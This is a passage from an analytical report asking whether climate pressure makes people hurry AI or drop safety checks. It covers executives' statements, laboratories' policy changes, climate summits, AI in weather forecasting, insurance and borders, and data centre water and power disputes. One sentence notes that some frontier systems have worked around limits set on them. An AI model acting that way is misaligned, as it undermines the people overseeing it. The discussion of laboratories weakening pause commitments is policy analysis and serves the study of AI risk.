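Schmidt and Huang were both defending energy use. Letting a company burn more gas to power its computers means accepting more climate damage now in the hope of less later. It doesn't follow that the company may release a model before finishing its safety tests. Someone can support the first without the second, as Huang does.

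The argument about energy would support less thorough testing only if the AI that helps the climate were the same AI that needs the long tests, testing significantly delayed the benefit, and the harm from that delay exceeded the danger that the tests remove.

Joshi's results are evidence against the first claim for existing tools, although it could become true if general systems begin to make major discoveries in energy. The second claim is sometimes true. However, a serious safety trial might take a year, while building the power plants an AI had designed would take much longer, and planners could do some of the preparation during the trial.

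The case for haste mostly fails on the third. McAleese guesses that a year of safety work lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point. If so, with about eight billion people alive, that year saves 80 million lives on average, compared with two to four million deaths from the delay in the invented case. Someone who thought the work lowered the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point would reach the opposite conclusion, because it would then save about 800,000 lives. So disagreement about haste depends mostly on how dangerous people think AI is and how much they think safety work helps, and hardly at all on how bad they expect climate change to be.

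One argument can also become the other for less logical reasons. A politician who has told voters for years that AI will save the climate may find it awkward to explain why a regulator is holding back a new model. None of the four executives has cited climate change as a reason to oppose a safety test, but others could use their statements to do so.

### The reasons people give for changing safety rules

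Executives can talk about the far future without committing to anything. The reasons people give when they loosen or tighten a rule are better evidence, because those reasons are tied to a decision.

DeepMind's own history includes one such decision. When Google bought the company in 2014, Hassabis obtained a promise that the military would never use its technology. Google has since dropped that restriction. Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised, and he replied that "the world's become a much more dangerous place" and that democratic values might not prevail. He also pointed out that anyone can now download fairly good models from other developers. The man who called AI the cavalry for the climate didn't mention the climate when he explained why a limit on AI had gone. (Climate damage might contribute to a dangerous world, but the conflict research suggests that its share is small.)

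In the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, officials treat climate policy as an obstacle. The plan, whose main title is *Winning the Race*, aims to remove regulations that slow AI and to build data centres and power plants quickly. In it, the White House rejects "radical climate dogma" and directs the federal standards agency to delete references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The US has most of the leading AI laboratories, and it is hurrying AI while its government plays down climate change. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the hurry came from a belief that AI will rescue us from climate change.

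Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, changed its safety policy in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported that under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This looks a lot like the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team's safety depends on how far ahead it is. Competition explains the decision well without climate change as a factor.

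Then, in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. One of his concerns was that AI systems were beginning to help improve themselves. Altman agreed and also promised to admit evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI would probably improve carbon removal and clean energy, yet he wants a slower pace, so people can believe that AI will help the climate without favoring speed.

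This dispute also centred on competition. Dina describes a letter in which more than 1,300 laboratory employees wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Huang rejected this, saying nobody is forcing the laboratories to release untested products. Two weeks after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump, who had promised never to "stifle" AI, presented it as a way for the industry to police itself.

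### AI at the climate summits

If climate pressure makes officials impatient with checks on AI, the yearly UN climate conferences are an obvious place to look for that impatience. Many attendees sincerely want faster action, and some represent countries that climate change is already damaging.

At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, the organisers launched an AI Climate Institute to build AI skills in developing countries. ITU, the UN's agency for digital technology, describes AI as a "transformative enabler" of climate action. The institute's training would spread the use of AI, but it wouldn't shorten the testing of AI systems.

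A year later, COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, produced a larger initiative, the Antalya AI Pledge. WAM's *COP31’s Antalya AI Pledge to tackle artificial intelligence’s climate footprint* (2026) lists its four areas: cleaner power and hardware for AI, responsible design and purchasing, reporting of environmental effects, and support for climate uses of AI in poorer countries. "Responsible" here mostly means meeting sustainability standards and recycling equipment. None of the four areas covers testing AI for dangerous behaviour, whether to require more of it or to exempt anyone from it.

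The pledge is also weak. Its text creates "no new obligations", according to The Rio Times' *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026). It had 80 endorsements and 271 commitments on the first day, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026), but only about ten of the endorsers were countries. The United States, China, the European Union, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed, according to Head Topics' *COP31 Launches Antalya AI Pledge and Global Guidance on AI Transparency*, so the pledge lacked those with the most influence over frontier AI.

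Some of the summit's announcements did favour speed. Hindustan Times' *COP31 pushes industrial electrification, responsible AI as climate priorities* describes an AI-Enabled Cleantech Initiative that aims to move promising technologies from pilot projects into wider commercial use. The initiative concerns clean technology, not frontier models, and a pilot is more often a small project that nobody has funded to expand than a safety check. But some pilots do check safety, so this is the nearest thing at either summit to impatience with testing.

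The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, in effect answered Schmidt and Huang. He called AI a double-edged sword and said the world can't ask people to accept higher bills, more pollution and deeper inequality today in return for promises of a better tomorrow. In guidance published at the same summit, a UN-backed initiative urged governments to keep human oversight of early warnings and other climate services. The people with the strongest climate motives in Antalya mostly asked for more checks on AI.

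The table compares the reasons.

| Decision or statement | Direction | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google drops DeepMind's limit on military use | Fewer limits | A more dangerous world, widely available rival models |
| US AI Action Plan (2025) | Faster | Winning a global race |
| Anthropic weakens its pause commitment (February 2026) | Faster | Competitors might not pause |
| Laboratory employees' letter (2026) | Slower, with auditors | No company can easily slow down alone |
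| *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) | Slower | AI is starting to help improve itself |
| Zuckerberg's reply (September 2026) | No joint slowdown | A company can delay its own models |
| White House accord (September 2026) | More checks, all voluntary | Self-policing without binding rules |
| AI Climate Institute, COP30 (2025) | Wider use | Climate action in developing countries |
| Antalya AI Pledge, COP31 (2026) | Cleaner AI, more climate uses | Climate change and AI's own footprint |

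Climate is the main reason given in only two rows of the table, both about summits, and neither of those decisions loosened a safety rule. People who did loosen a safety rule cited competition from rivals.

### Self-interest and sincerity

Huang profits when people build more data centres, and in June 2026 Nvidia was worth roughly $5 trillion. The company's head of sustainability, Josh Parker, also argues that AI is a net good for the climate, in an interview with Heatmap that covers Nvidia's work with both fossil fuel and clean energy companies. Profiting from a claim doesn't make it false, but these statements are little evidence of why Nvidia wants to grow, since it would want to sell as many chips if the climate were stable.

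An AI executive's public claim that AI will fix the climate is only weak evidence that he is in a hurry because of climate change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one executive in five is sincerely in a hurry for that reason. Suppose also that 90% of those executives would make the claim in public, and that 70% of the others would too, because it sounds good. Hearing an executive make the claim should then raise the chance that he is sincere from 20% to only about 24%. A statement that goes against the speaker's interests is stronger evidence of sincerity. When Hassabis says that AGI carries significant risk, he gives regulators a reason to restrict his own company, so there is less reason to doubt that he means it.

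An insincere argument could still change what other people do. A minister who has watched a flood destroy a town might believe Huang's argument more firmly than Huang does. There is little sign that such arguments have persuaded the American public, which was sceptical of AI's environmental benefits in the AP-NORC poll.

Someone who doesn't mention climate change may still be worried about it, because people choose their reasons to suit their audience. An American executive who was privately desperate about climate change would do better to talk about China when dealing with an administration that rejects "climate dogma". The same executive might talk only about climate at the summit in Antalya. The Action Plan's case for speed leaves out climate, which is good evidence that climate doesn't motivate the White House, since it has no reason to hide a concern it mocks. It is weaker evidence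 about the laboratories' motives.

Private records would be more informative, and lawsuits have made a few of them public. In a 2015 email released in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He wrote this months before they founded OpenAI, and the reason he gave for building AI first was competition with Google.

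## AI already used for weather, disasters, insurance and borders

Weather offices, insurers and border agencies already use AI to deal with harms that climate change makes worse. Their records are better evidence than an executive's speech because they can show whether anyone skipped a check. The same three tests apply: there was climate pressure, someone shortened or dropped a check on AI, and no other explanation fits better.

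### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for air movement, heat and moisture to work out what happens in each box next. This takes hours on a supercomputer. A learned model is trained on past weather instead of using these equations. During training, a computer gives the model the state of the atmosphere at one moment, compares its prediction for a few hours later with what happened, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. After training on decades of such examples, the model can make a forecast in minutes. To predict ten days ahead in six-hour steps, it runs 40 times, using each prediction as the input for the next.

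Learned weather models still depend on physics-based ones. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and they usually start each forecast from a physics-based system's estimate of the current atmosphere. They also need much less computing power to run. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports an estimate that the AI version of the main US global model needs only 0.3% of the original's computing resources.

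Climate change makes forecasts more valuable, but it also makes forecasting harder for models trained on past weather. The equations of motion in physics-based models hold at 45 °C as well as at 35 °C, but a learned model's training data may include no 45 °C days for a given place. An agency that rushed a learned model into use because the weather was getting worse could therefore find that it failed on the days when forecasts mattered most.

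### How the forecasting centres tested it

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which about 35 countries support, produces some of the world's best forecasts. *AIFS* (2024) describes the centre's machine-learning model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System. ECMWF researchers compared the model's forecasts with direct observations and with their own reconstructions of the weather, and ran the model four times a day alongside the physics-based one.

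ECMWF began using its AI forecasting model in official operations in February 2025. It reported that the model beat physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast (ECMWF, 2025). The centre kept its physics-based model running. In July it added an *ensemble*, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that show users a range of possible outcomes.

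Running the two systems together revealed the learned model's strengths and faults. *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* (Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan) describes a snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 of a kind that occurs there about once a century. The learned model forecast it accurately four days ahead, although its training data contained little or nothing like it. Earlier versions had produced too much light rain, so the developers added limits that prevent impossible values, such as negative rainfall. The model also struggled with small-scale extremes. In the 2025 hurricane season it predicted storms' paths better than ECMWF's physics-based model, but Local 10 reports that it had no skill in predicting their strength. Forecasters could see this and use other models for strength.

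The US National Hurricane Center was similarly careful. Its science officer, Wallace Hogsett, said that staff and partners thoroughly tested AI tools before using any for operational decisions (WLRN, *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting*, 2026). *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* (Norcross, 2026) adds that Google let forecasters run its DeepMind model on past storms before the 2025 season. The Center then treated it as one of many models.

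The Center belongs to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which also runs the National Weather Service. In December 2025 NOAA began using three global AI weather systems in its operations. The first is a machine-learning model that imitates NOAA's main physics-based model. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) say in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* that they made it by adapting a DeepMind model. The second produces an ensemble of AI forecasts. The third combines that ensemble with the physics-based one, and it consistently beat both in NOAA's first tests, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

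NOAA began adapting DeepMind's model before the Trump administration's staff cuts in early 2025, so the cuts don't explain why it started. Its stated reasons were accuracy, speed and lower computing costs. The National Weather Service lost roughly 600 people in the cuts, and some offices launched fewer weather balloons. The global models don't replace the people who left, because forecasters still have to warn counties about tornadoes. Fewer balloons also make AI forecasts worse, because the models start from the same observations as conventional ones. Even if the cuts sped up adoption, they came from a drive to shrink the government, so they would not be an example of climate pressure.

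### Storms a model has never seen

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how FourCastNet, an AI weather model, handles storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015, and a second without any example that contained a tropical storm of about Category 3 or stronger, on a scale of 1 to 5. This removed a quarter of the data, so they trained a third version with a random quarter missing but the strong storms left in. Two more versions each lacked strong storms from only one ocean region. They trained each version five times to check that the results weren't a fluke.

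Then they tested each version on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The versions trained on strong storms did fairly well but somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. The version trained without strong storms failed. Its forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 began with the storm weakening and ended with a moderate Category 3, but the real storm reached Category 5. If forecasters had started it from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it would have predicted that the storm would weaken towards strengths within that data.

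The failing version was as accurate as the others on ordinary weather around the world, so an agency that checked only average accuracy would have approved it. This is the best reason to insist on tests for extreme events.

Encouragingly, the experiment also found that versions trained on strong storms in the Atlantic but not the western Pacific, or the reverse, could partly predict them in the other region. A follow-up described by Smart Cities Dive (2026) found that adding as few as five simulated extreme events to the training data could substantially improve forecasts of such events. But FourCastNet is an older model, and Sun and colleagues only speculate that their result applies to other models.

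A later study by Zhang and co-authors seemed to confirm the worry. It compared three AI models with ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models underestimated how often places would break records and by how much, and their errors grew with that margin.

Two studies from October 2026 argue that this comparison was unfair. The models it tested each gave a single forecast, and they were trained to predict the average of all plausible outcomes. Suppose a town's record is 41 °C, and next Tuesday has a 30% chance of reaching 43 °C and a 70% chance of reaching 38 °C. The average is 39.5 °C, so a model that predicted it perfectly would give no sign of a possible record. An ensemble of forecasts would show the 30% chance.

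Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, therefore compared ensembles. They looked at records for heat in 2022 and counted how many were hotter than every member of each ensemble, so that a forecaster would have had no warning. The physics-based ensemble missed 39–45% of records in this way. Two learned ensembles missed only 9–17% and 11–21%. However, the physics-based ensemble missed only 9–16% after a standard statistical correction, which weather offices commonly apply. (A forecast that predicted records everywhere would never miss one, so the researchers also used scores that penalise false alarms. The learned ensembles beat the corrected one on those.)

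Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond the record*. The four learned ensembles they tested did better than the physics-based one for both heat and cold records at almost every forecast range. Their advantage for wind was smaller with more extreme records and at longer forecast ranges. The researchers also found that changing the reference dataset could reverse a ranking of models, so a weather office needs to choose that dataset carefully.

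Both studies cover a single year, and neither tested its models by removing training data, as was done with FourCastNet. Their results may be compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, because a heatwave slightly beyond the local record may resemble heatwaves elsewhere, whereas the data contain few storms like a Category 5 hurricane.

### Two hurricane seasons

The 2025 Atlantic season was the first in which the Hurricane Center used AI models in live operations. It was a demanding test, with three Category 5 hurricanes, the second-highest number on record. The Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that the DeepMind model's track forecasts were slightly better than the official ones for the first three days. Preliminary figures in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025)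 put the model's average error at five days at 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US physics-based model.

Hurricane Melissa affected the forecasters' trust in the DeepMind model the most. When Melissa was only a Category 1 storm, the National Hurricane Center predicted that it would reach Category 5. The Center had never made that prediction at such an early stage. In *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, Freedman (2025) reports that the forecasters said the DeepMind model made them more confident about three days before Melissa devastated Jamaica. Unlike ECMWF's model, DeepMind's was trained on records of past hurricanes' actual strength.

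In 2026 the Center relied on the model more heavily. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that physics-based models gave conflicting forecasts for the storm before it had a name, while the DeepMind model was more consistent. The forecasters followed it closely and predicted a Category 2 hurricane from their first advisory. According to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm, while conventional models had first pointed towards Louisiana. However, the DeepMind model predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the Center's own blend of models.

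More generally, AI models are still weak at forecasting storm strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), a study by French researchers and the insurer AXA, found that DeepMind's model located about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but tended to underestimate peak winds. A forecast that gets the landfall right but underestimates the storm's strength could leave a city seriously underprepared.

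Before Isaias, the Center had tested the AI model on old storms, watched it through a full season and published a comparison with every rival. A sceptic could still call this a shortened check. The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy told KJZZ that forecasters are unused to a new model becoming the best so quickly, and are uneasy about not knowing why it is right. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the Center now includes the model in some of its standard blends, and that specialists still decide how much weight each model deserves. The Center adopted the model quickly because its results were strong. Climate change gave forecasters a reason to want better predictions, since more storms now strengthen quickly, but it didn't lead them to skip the tests.

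A finance ministry could later close a physics-based forecasting system to pay for flood repairs because a learned model costs a fraction of a supercomputer. This would remove the forecasts that expose the learned model's mistakes. It would also damage the learned models themselves. ECMWF's director-general, Florian Pappenberger, says in The Standard that AI forecasting is still grounded in physics-based models. No major weather service seems to have done this.

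### Flood alerts and monsoon forecasts

People are probably most likely to accept an untested warning system in poorer countries, because many of these countries have no good alternative. Google says it provides river-flood forecasts up to seven days ahead in more than 150 countries. Its system uses data from rivers with gauges to learn how rainfall turns into river flow, then applies this to rivers without gauges.

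Google's researchers published a test of the method in *Nature* in 2024. They withheld a river's gauge data during training, to imitate a river without a gauge, and then checked the forecasts against that data. Forecasts made five days ahead were about as reliable as same-day estimates from the leading global system, which the European Union runs. Google was testing its own product, but other scientists reviewed the paper and could use much of the data.

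The reach figure counts places where a forecast exists, not people who received one. In Bihar, a flood-prone state in India, the economists Maulik Jagnani and Rohini Pande ran an independent field experiment in which local volunteers passed on flood warnings. Households in villages with volunteers were more likely to hear about a flood in time and to prepare for it.

The system also forecasts only floods from rivers that rise after rain, so it would not foresee a glacier collapse like the one in Nepal in August 2026. A minister who thought it covered all floods might neglect to install sensors below glaciers. Such misplaced confidence seems a more realistic danger than a faulty alert.

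The largest example of AI forecasts for farmers is in India, where the agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers predictions of the monsoon's arrival in 2025, up to four weeks ahead. Farmers can lose their seed in a dry spell if they sow too early, or part of the growing season if they wait too long. The forecasts combined machine-learning models from Google and ECMWF with historical rainfall records. That year the rains arrived early in the south, then stalled for about three weeks on their way north, and the ministry warned farmers of the pause.

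A team at the University of Chicago helped choose the models by comparing their past predictions with decades of rainfall data. One of the leaders of this work, Pedram Hassanzadeh, had shown how such models can fail in his experiment with the missing hurricanes. The people who checked the forecasts had also helped design them, so the check was not independent.

An earlier randomised trial in 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India, tested whether such forecasts are useful. Farmers who learned that the monsoon would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who received good news spent more on their crops. The trial used a forecast from an older statistical method, so it shows that farmers act on these messages but not that the newer AI messages are accurate. Accuracy matters because if 38 million farmers acted on one wrong forecast, they would all make the same mistake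 in the same month.

Neither programme passes the second test. Warming has probably strengthened the case for both, but the organisers tested the forecasts first, and most recipients had no better warning system whose checks anyone could have dropped.

### Who gets help after a storm

After Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, the charity GiveDirectly used a Google tool that finds damaged buildings in satellite and aerial images. It combined the results with poverty data and offered $700 each to about 3,500 people, without requiring them to apply or wait for an inspector. It made the offers through a phone app that many recipients of food benefits use.

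This is closer to an early sign, because climate pressure was present and an algorithm made part of a decision that government agencies make with forms and inspections. But the charity had no inspection rule to drop, and it had already used the app to send people money during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mistakes also had mild consequences. Someone with an intact roof might get $700, and someone with a ruined house and no smartphone would get nothing from this scheme but could still apply for government aid.

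It would be more serious if an algorithm's answer were final. In Togo, the government used satellite images and phone records to choose who should get emergency cash during the pandemic. Researchers who studied the scheme reported in *Nature* in 2022 that it wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer poor people than choosing by district would have, but 9–35% more than using a complete national register of households, which Togo didn't have. The government was choosing between imperfect methods in an emergency, and the AI was better than the others available. A government facing a drought with no register might reasonably do the same, but if it kept the algorithm for ten years instead of building a register, people would be right to complain.

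In the United States, documented failures in handling disaster claims have mostly been human ones. In 2024, Florida's insurance regulator fined the insurer Heritage $1 million for failings such as missed deadlines in its handling of Hurricane Ian claims. No regulator seems to have found that an AI system wrongly refused aid or claims on a large scale after a climate disaster, perhaps partly because claimants rarely learn how a company reached its decision.

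### Insurance in fire zones

Climate change is putting pressure on insurers. State Farm, the largest home insurer in California, stopped selling new home policies there in 2023, citing wildfire risk, building costs and the price of its own insurance. In 2024 it said it would not renew about 72,000 policies. The same year, a US Senate committee found that insurers were dropping customers fastest in the counties with the greatest climate risk.

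Many insurers now use machine learning to score a property's wildfire risk or to inspect its roof in aerial photographs. The photographs replace or reduce visits by human inspectors, which are a normal check in the sense of the second test. But the same insurers also use the photographs far from any fire. In 2024 the New York privacy lawyer Albert Fox Cahn said Travelers had told him it would end his cover after AI analysis of aerial images found moss on his roof. Moss is not a climate disaster, and because photographs are cheaper than inspectors, insurers would presumably use them in a stable climate too.

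An invented example shows why a follow-up visit matters. Suppose that 5% of an insurer's 100,000 customers have a dangerous roof, and that the software finds 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It flags 4,500 dangerous roofs and 4,750 sound ones, so more than half of the flagged customers have sound roofs, even though the software seems quite accurate. If an inspector visits every flagged house, the company pays for some unnecessary visits. If the company cancels policies without inspecting, thousands of families with sound roofs lose their insurance, perhaps in a county where no other company will sell them any.

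Regulators have mostly responded by adding safeguards. Since 2022, California has required insurers to tell customers their wildfire score and let them appeal against it. State law also bars insurers from dropping homeowners in and around a declared wildfire disaster area for a year. Pennsylvania's regulator warned insurers in 2024 against ending cover over cosmetic problems seen in aerial images. In December 2023 the association of US state insurance regulators adopted a model bulletin asking insurers to keep a written programme for controlling their AI systems, and many states have since issued their own versions.

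A decision in California comes closer to the claim than any other in this section. For decades the state had made insurers base the wildfire part of their prices on past losses, averaged over at least 20 years. Insurers said these prices were too low because fires were getting worse, and they began to leave. In December 2024 the state's insurance commissioner allowed them to use catastrophe models instead, which simulate thousands of possible fire seasons. Some of these models use machine learning, though others rely mostly on conventional simulation. In return, insurers had to sell more policies in high-risk areas.

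Climate pressure was a major reason for the change. Insurers also wanted higher prices, but their case was much more persuasive because fires had made the old prices unprofitable, so the two causes are hard to separate. The case fails the second test because the commissioner replaced the ban with a review that each model has to pass before an insurer can use it, much as Kenya replaced a blanket prohibition with case-by-case approval. The department completed the first of these reviews in 2025. If it had accepted models without reviewing them, to stop insurers from leaving, this would have been a good example of an early sign.

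### Borders

Campaigners and some scholars argue that rich countries are building automated borders to keep out people displaced by climate change. *Global Climate Wall*, a 2021 report by the Transnational Institute, an activist research group in Amsterdam, calculated that seven rich countries with high emissions spent $33.1 billion on border and immigration enforcement between 2013 and 2018, and $14.4 billion on helping poorer countries deal with climate change. The figures give some indication of these countries' priorities, but they don't show that governments bought border equipment because of climate change.

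Even the first test is difficult to meet for borders. The World Bank's *Groundswell* report projected in 2021 that gradual climate damage could cause up to 216 million people to move by 2050, but within their own countries. Most of the people who reached Europe in 2015, when its governments began to tighten border control sharply, were fleeing wars in Syria, Afghanistan and Iraq. Drought may have contributed to the Syrian war, but the people who bought the border cameras were responding to arrivals, whatever their cause.

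Some checks on border AI are weaker than those elsewhere. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires two people to confirm a match from certain systems that identify people by their face or fingerprints, but it lets governments waive this for border control, migration and asylum if they consider the rule disproportionate. It also gives the EU's large migration databases until the end of 2030 to comply. Before the Act, the EU paid for trials of iBorderCtrl, a system meant to detect lies from travellers' faces. In an early test on 32 people, it was right about 76% of the time. If one traveller in a hundred were lying, a system with that accuracy would flag about 31 honest people for each liar it caught, and it would miss about one liar in four.

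These exemptions have a simpler explanation than climate change. European governments want to reduce migration, many of their voters agree, and people without citizenship have little power to object. The United States is an even clearer case. In 2025, under a president who calls climate change a hoax, Congress provided about $6 billion for border technology, including towers that detect people automatically. Congress kept some check on the towers by requiring the border agency to test and accept their autonomous functions before spending the money on them.

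The link between climate migration and AI surveillance has so far been asserted but not shown. It could become real if heat or crop failure drove large numbers of people across borders and a government then cited them as its reason for using an AI surveillance system early. A government document giving that reason would be evidence of the link.

### Why these failures differ from those of frontier AI

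Almost all of the systems in this section are narrow. A weather model turns one set of numbers into another, and a roof-scoring program produces a score. Neither can write software, pursue a plan over several days or work around a limit that someone has set, as some frontier systems have done. When a narrow system fails, it gives a wrong answer to a question that people chose, which causes harm if someone relies on it. People could die if a forecast underestimated a hurricane, but the error would not spread by itself.

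Weather forecasts are also easier to check than the behaviour of frontier AI. Forecasters learn within days whether a model was right, and they can compare models thousands of times a year. This makes it easier to be cautious, which may be why weather agencies have behaved so well. Nobody has a thousand past catastrophes against which to test a frontier model. Insurance and border control fall between the two, because a rejected customer or traveller may never find out whether the software was wrong.

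Many narrow systems could still fail together. The leading weather models use the same reconstruction of past weather, so a gap in that data could affect forecasts in dozens of countries at once. Most of the systems here advise a person who makes the decision. The danger would grow if agencies let them act by themselves, for example by opening dam gates or by switching parts of a power network, as some grid operators are beginning to consider.

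The table sets each use against the three tests.

| Use | Climate pressure | Check kept or dropped | Better explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and hurricane forecasts | Present | Kept: tests on past weather, physics-based models still running | Accuracy, speed and cost | Not an early sign |
| River-flood alerts | Present | Kept, though the developer did most of the testing | No gauges or warnings before | Not an early sign |
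| Monsoon forecasts in India | Probably present | Kept: comparison with past rainfall | A cheap way to help farmers | Not an early sign |
| Cash after Hurricane Ian | Present | No existing check dropped | A method the charity already used | Not an early sign |
| Aerial images and risk scores in insurance | Present in fire zones | Fewer inspections, but new rights and warnings from regulators | Cost-cutting, including in safe areas | In doubt |
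| Catastrophe models in California | Present, and a main reason | Ban lifted, review of each model added | Insurers' wish for higher prices, which the fires strengthened | Closest case, but fails the second test |
| Automated border surveillance | Asserted | Weaker in parts of EU law | Opposition to migration | Not an early sign: link unproven |

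## Electricity and water: does climate stress speed or slow the building of AI?

Companies train and run frontier AI in data centres, buildings full of computers that need a lot of electricity and often a lot of water for cooling. Climate stress can therefore affect AI without changing anyone's attitude to risk. Air conditioners raise demand for power in a heatwave, just when the computers are hardest to cool, and a drought leaves less water. Officials could respond by delaying new data centres, or by waiving rules to keep the power on and construction going. American officials have done both since 2025, though climate was rarely their main reason.

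### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas. No project could move forward until the audit was complete. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) cites grid stability as the reason. Customers had asked ERCOT for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand it had ever met, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* adds that a state agency had asked 377 data centre firms about their water and power use, and only 28 had replied.

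ERCOT stopped approving the start-up of data centres of 75 megawatts or more, and paused its first group study of large new customers. The pause didn't cover places outside ERCOT's grid, such as El Paso, or projects that generate their own power. The law firm Gibson Dunn told clients in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that the pause was not a moratorium on development.

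Heat strains the Texas grid, but it can't explain the long queue of projects seeking power. Even if warming had added 10% to ERCOT's record peak of a little over 90 GW, a generous assumption, that would be only about 9 GW. According to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT in September conditionally placed 66 GW of new projects in its top tier and another 128 GW in a second tier that needs further study. It left 302 GW out of both tiers. Texas would have a shortage in a stable climate too, even if many of these projects never arrive, as the head of the state's utility commission expects.

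Prices and politics also mattered. In June, Abbott had ordered regulators to protect households from the cost of data centre expansion. He was running for re-election against Gina Hinojosa, who attacked him for welcoming the industry. Water was a more visible concern by September. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes how Abbott ordered an audit of data centres' water use that month, then told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing them permits. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* lists drought, pollution and an unstable grid among residents' worries.

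Abbott lost the election on 3 November. By 16 November the environmental agency was issuing permits again, although ERCOT's findings aren't due until 10 December. The separate pause on grid connections apparently still applied on 28 November. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, one of the first new permits went to SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, for a $24 billion data centre. Hinojosa takes office in January and has promised a moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules.

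The audit covers subsidies, power, water, effects on neighbours and who owns each project, but not what the computers will be used for. A company training a very dangerous model would answer the same questions as one storing photos.

### Drought and the courts

A drought contributed more directly to the end of a project in Henderson County, east of Dallas. Diode Ventures wanted to build a data centre beside Cedar Creek Lake that would reportedly have used 5 million gallons (19 million litres) of lake water a day by its fifth year. The Texas Tribune's *East Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash* (2026) reports that there had been little or no rain that year and the lake was low. The site was in the middle of a subdivision with hundreds of homes, and thousands of people signed a petition against the project. Diode withdrew in July, saying it couldn't meet the governor's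 standards for data centres. The low lake probably strengthened the opposition, but there were enough other objections that the project might have failed even in a wet year.

In Imperial County, California, a judge halted a data center complex of nearly a million square feet because the county had approved it without an environmental review. *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (KPBS, 2026) reports that opponents were worried about the power grid, water and air quality. A public agency had also refused cooling water to what appears to be the same project, and the developer sued (Fadilpasic, 2026, *The Largest Data Center In California Has Been Denied Water For Cooling*). The region depends on the Colorado River, which has shrunk during a long drought that warming has made worse. Climate stress was therefore part of the background, but it was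 not the legal basis for the ruling. The developer plans to appeal and has found other possible sites.

Courts can also end a delay quickly. In August, New Mexico's Supreme Court paused state proceedings on water and air permits for Project Jupiter, a data center that Oracle is building and OpenAI is expected to use. The court lifted the pause on 17 September without explanation. Boise State Public Radio's *Water can flow again for construction of massive Project Jupiter data center* (2026) reports that construction had already used 197 million gallons of water.

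Climate change was most clearly a reason for delay in Chile. In 2020, Google received approval for a data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, that would have used groundwater for cooling. Central Chile had been in drought for about a decade. In February 2024, an environmental court partly annulled the approval because the assessment had not properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. Google said later that year that it would restart the process with an air-cooled design.

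The Chilean ruling changed how Google planned to cool a building, but not how the company tests its models. The same is true in Arizona, where Tucson refused in 2025 to annex the site of a data centre called Project Blue, largely because of water. The developer kept the site, which lies outside the city, and changed the cooling system.

### Hundreds of local bans

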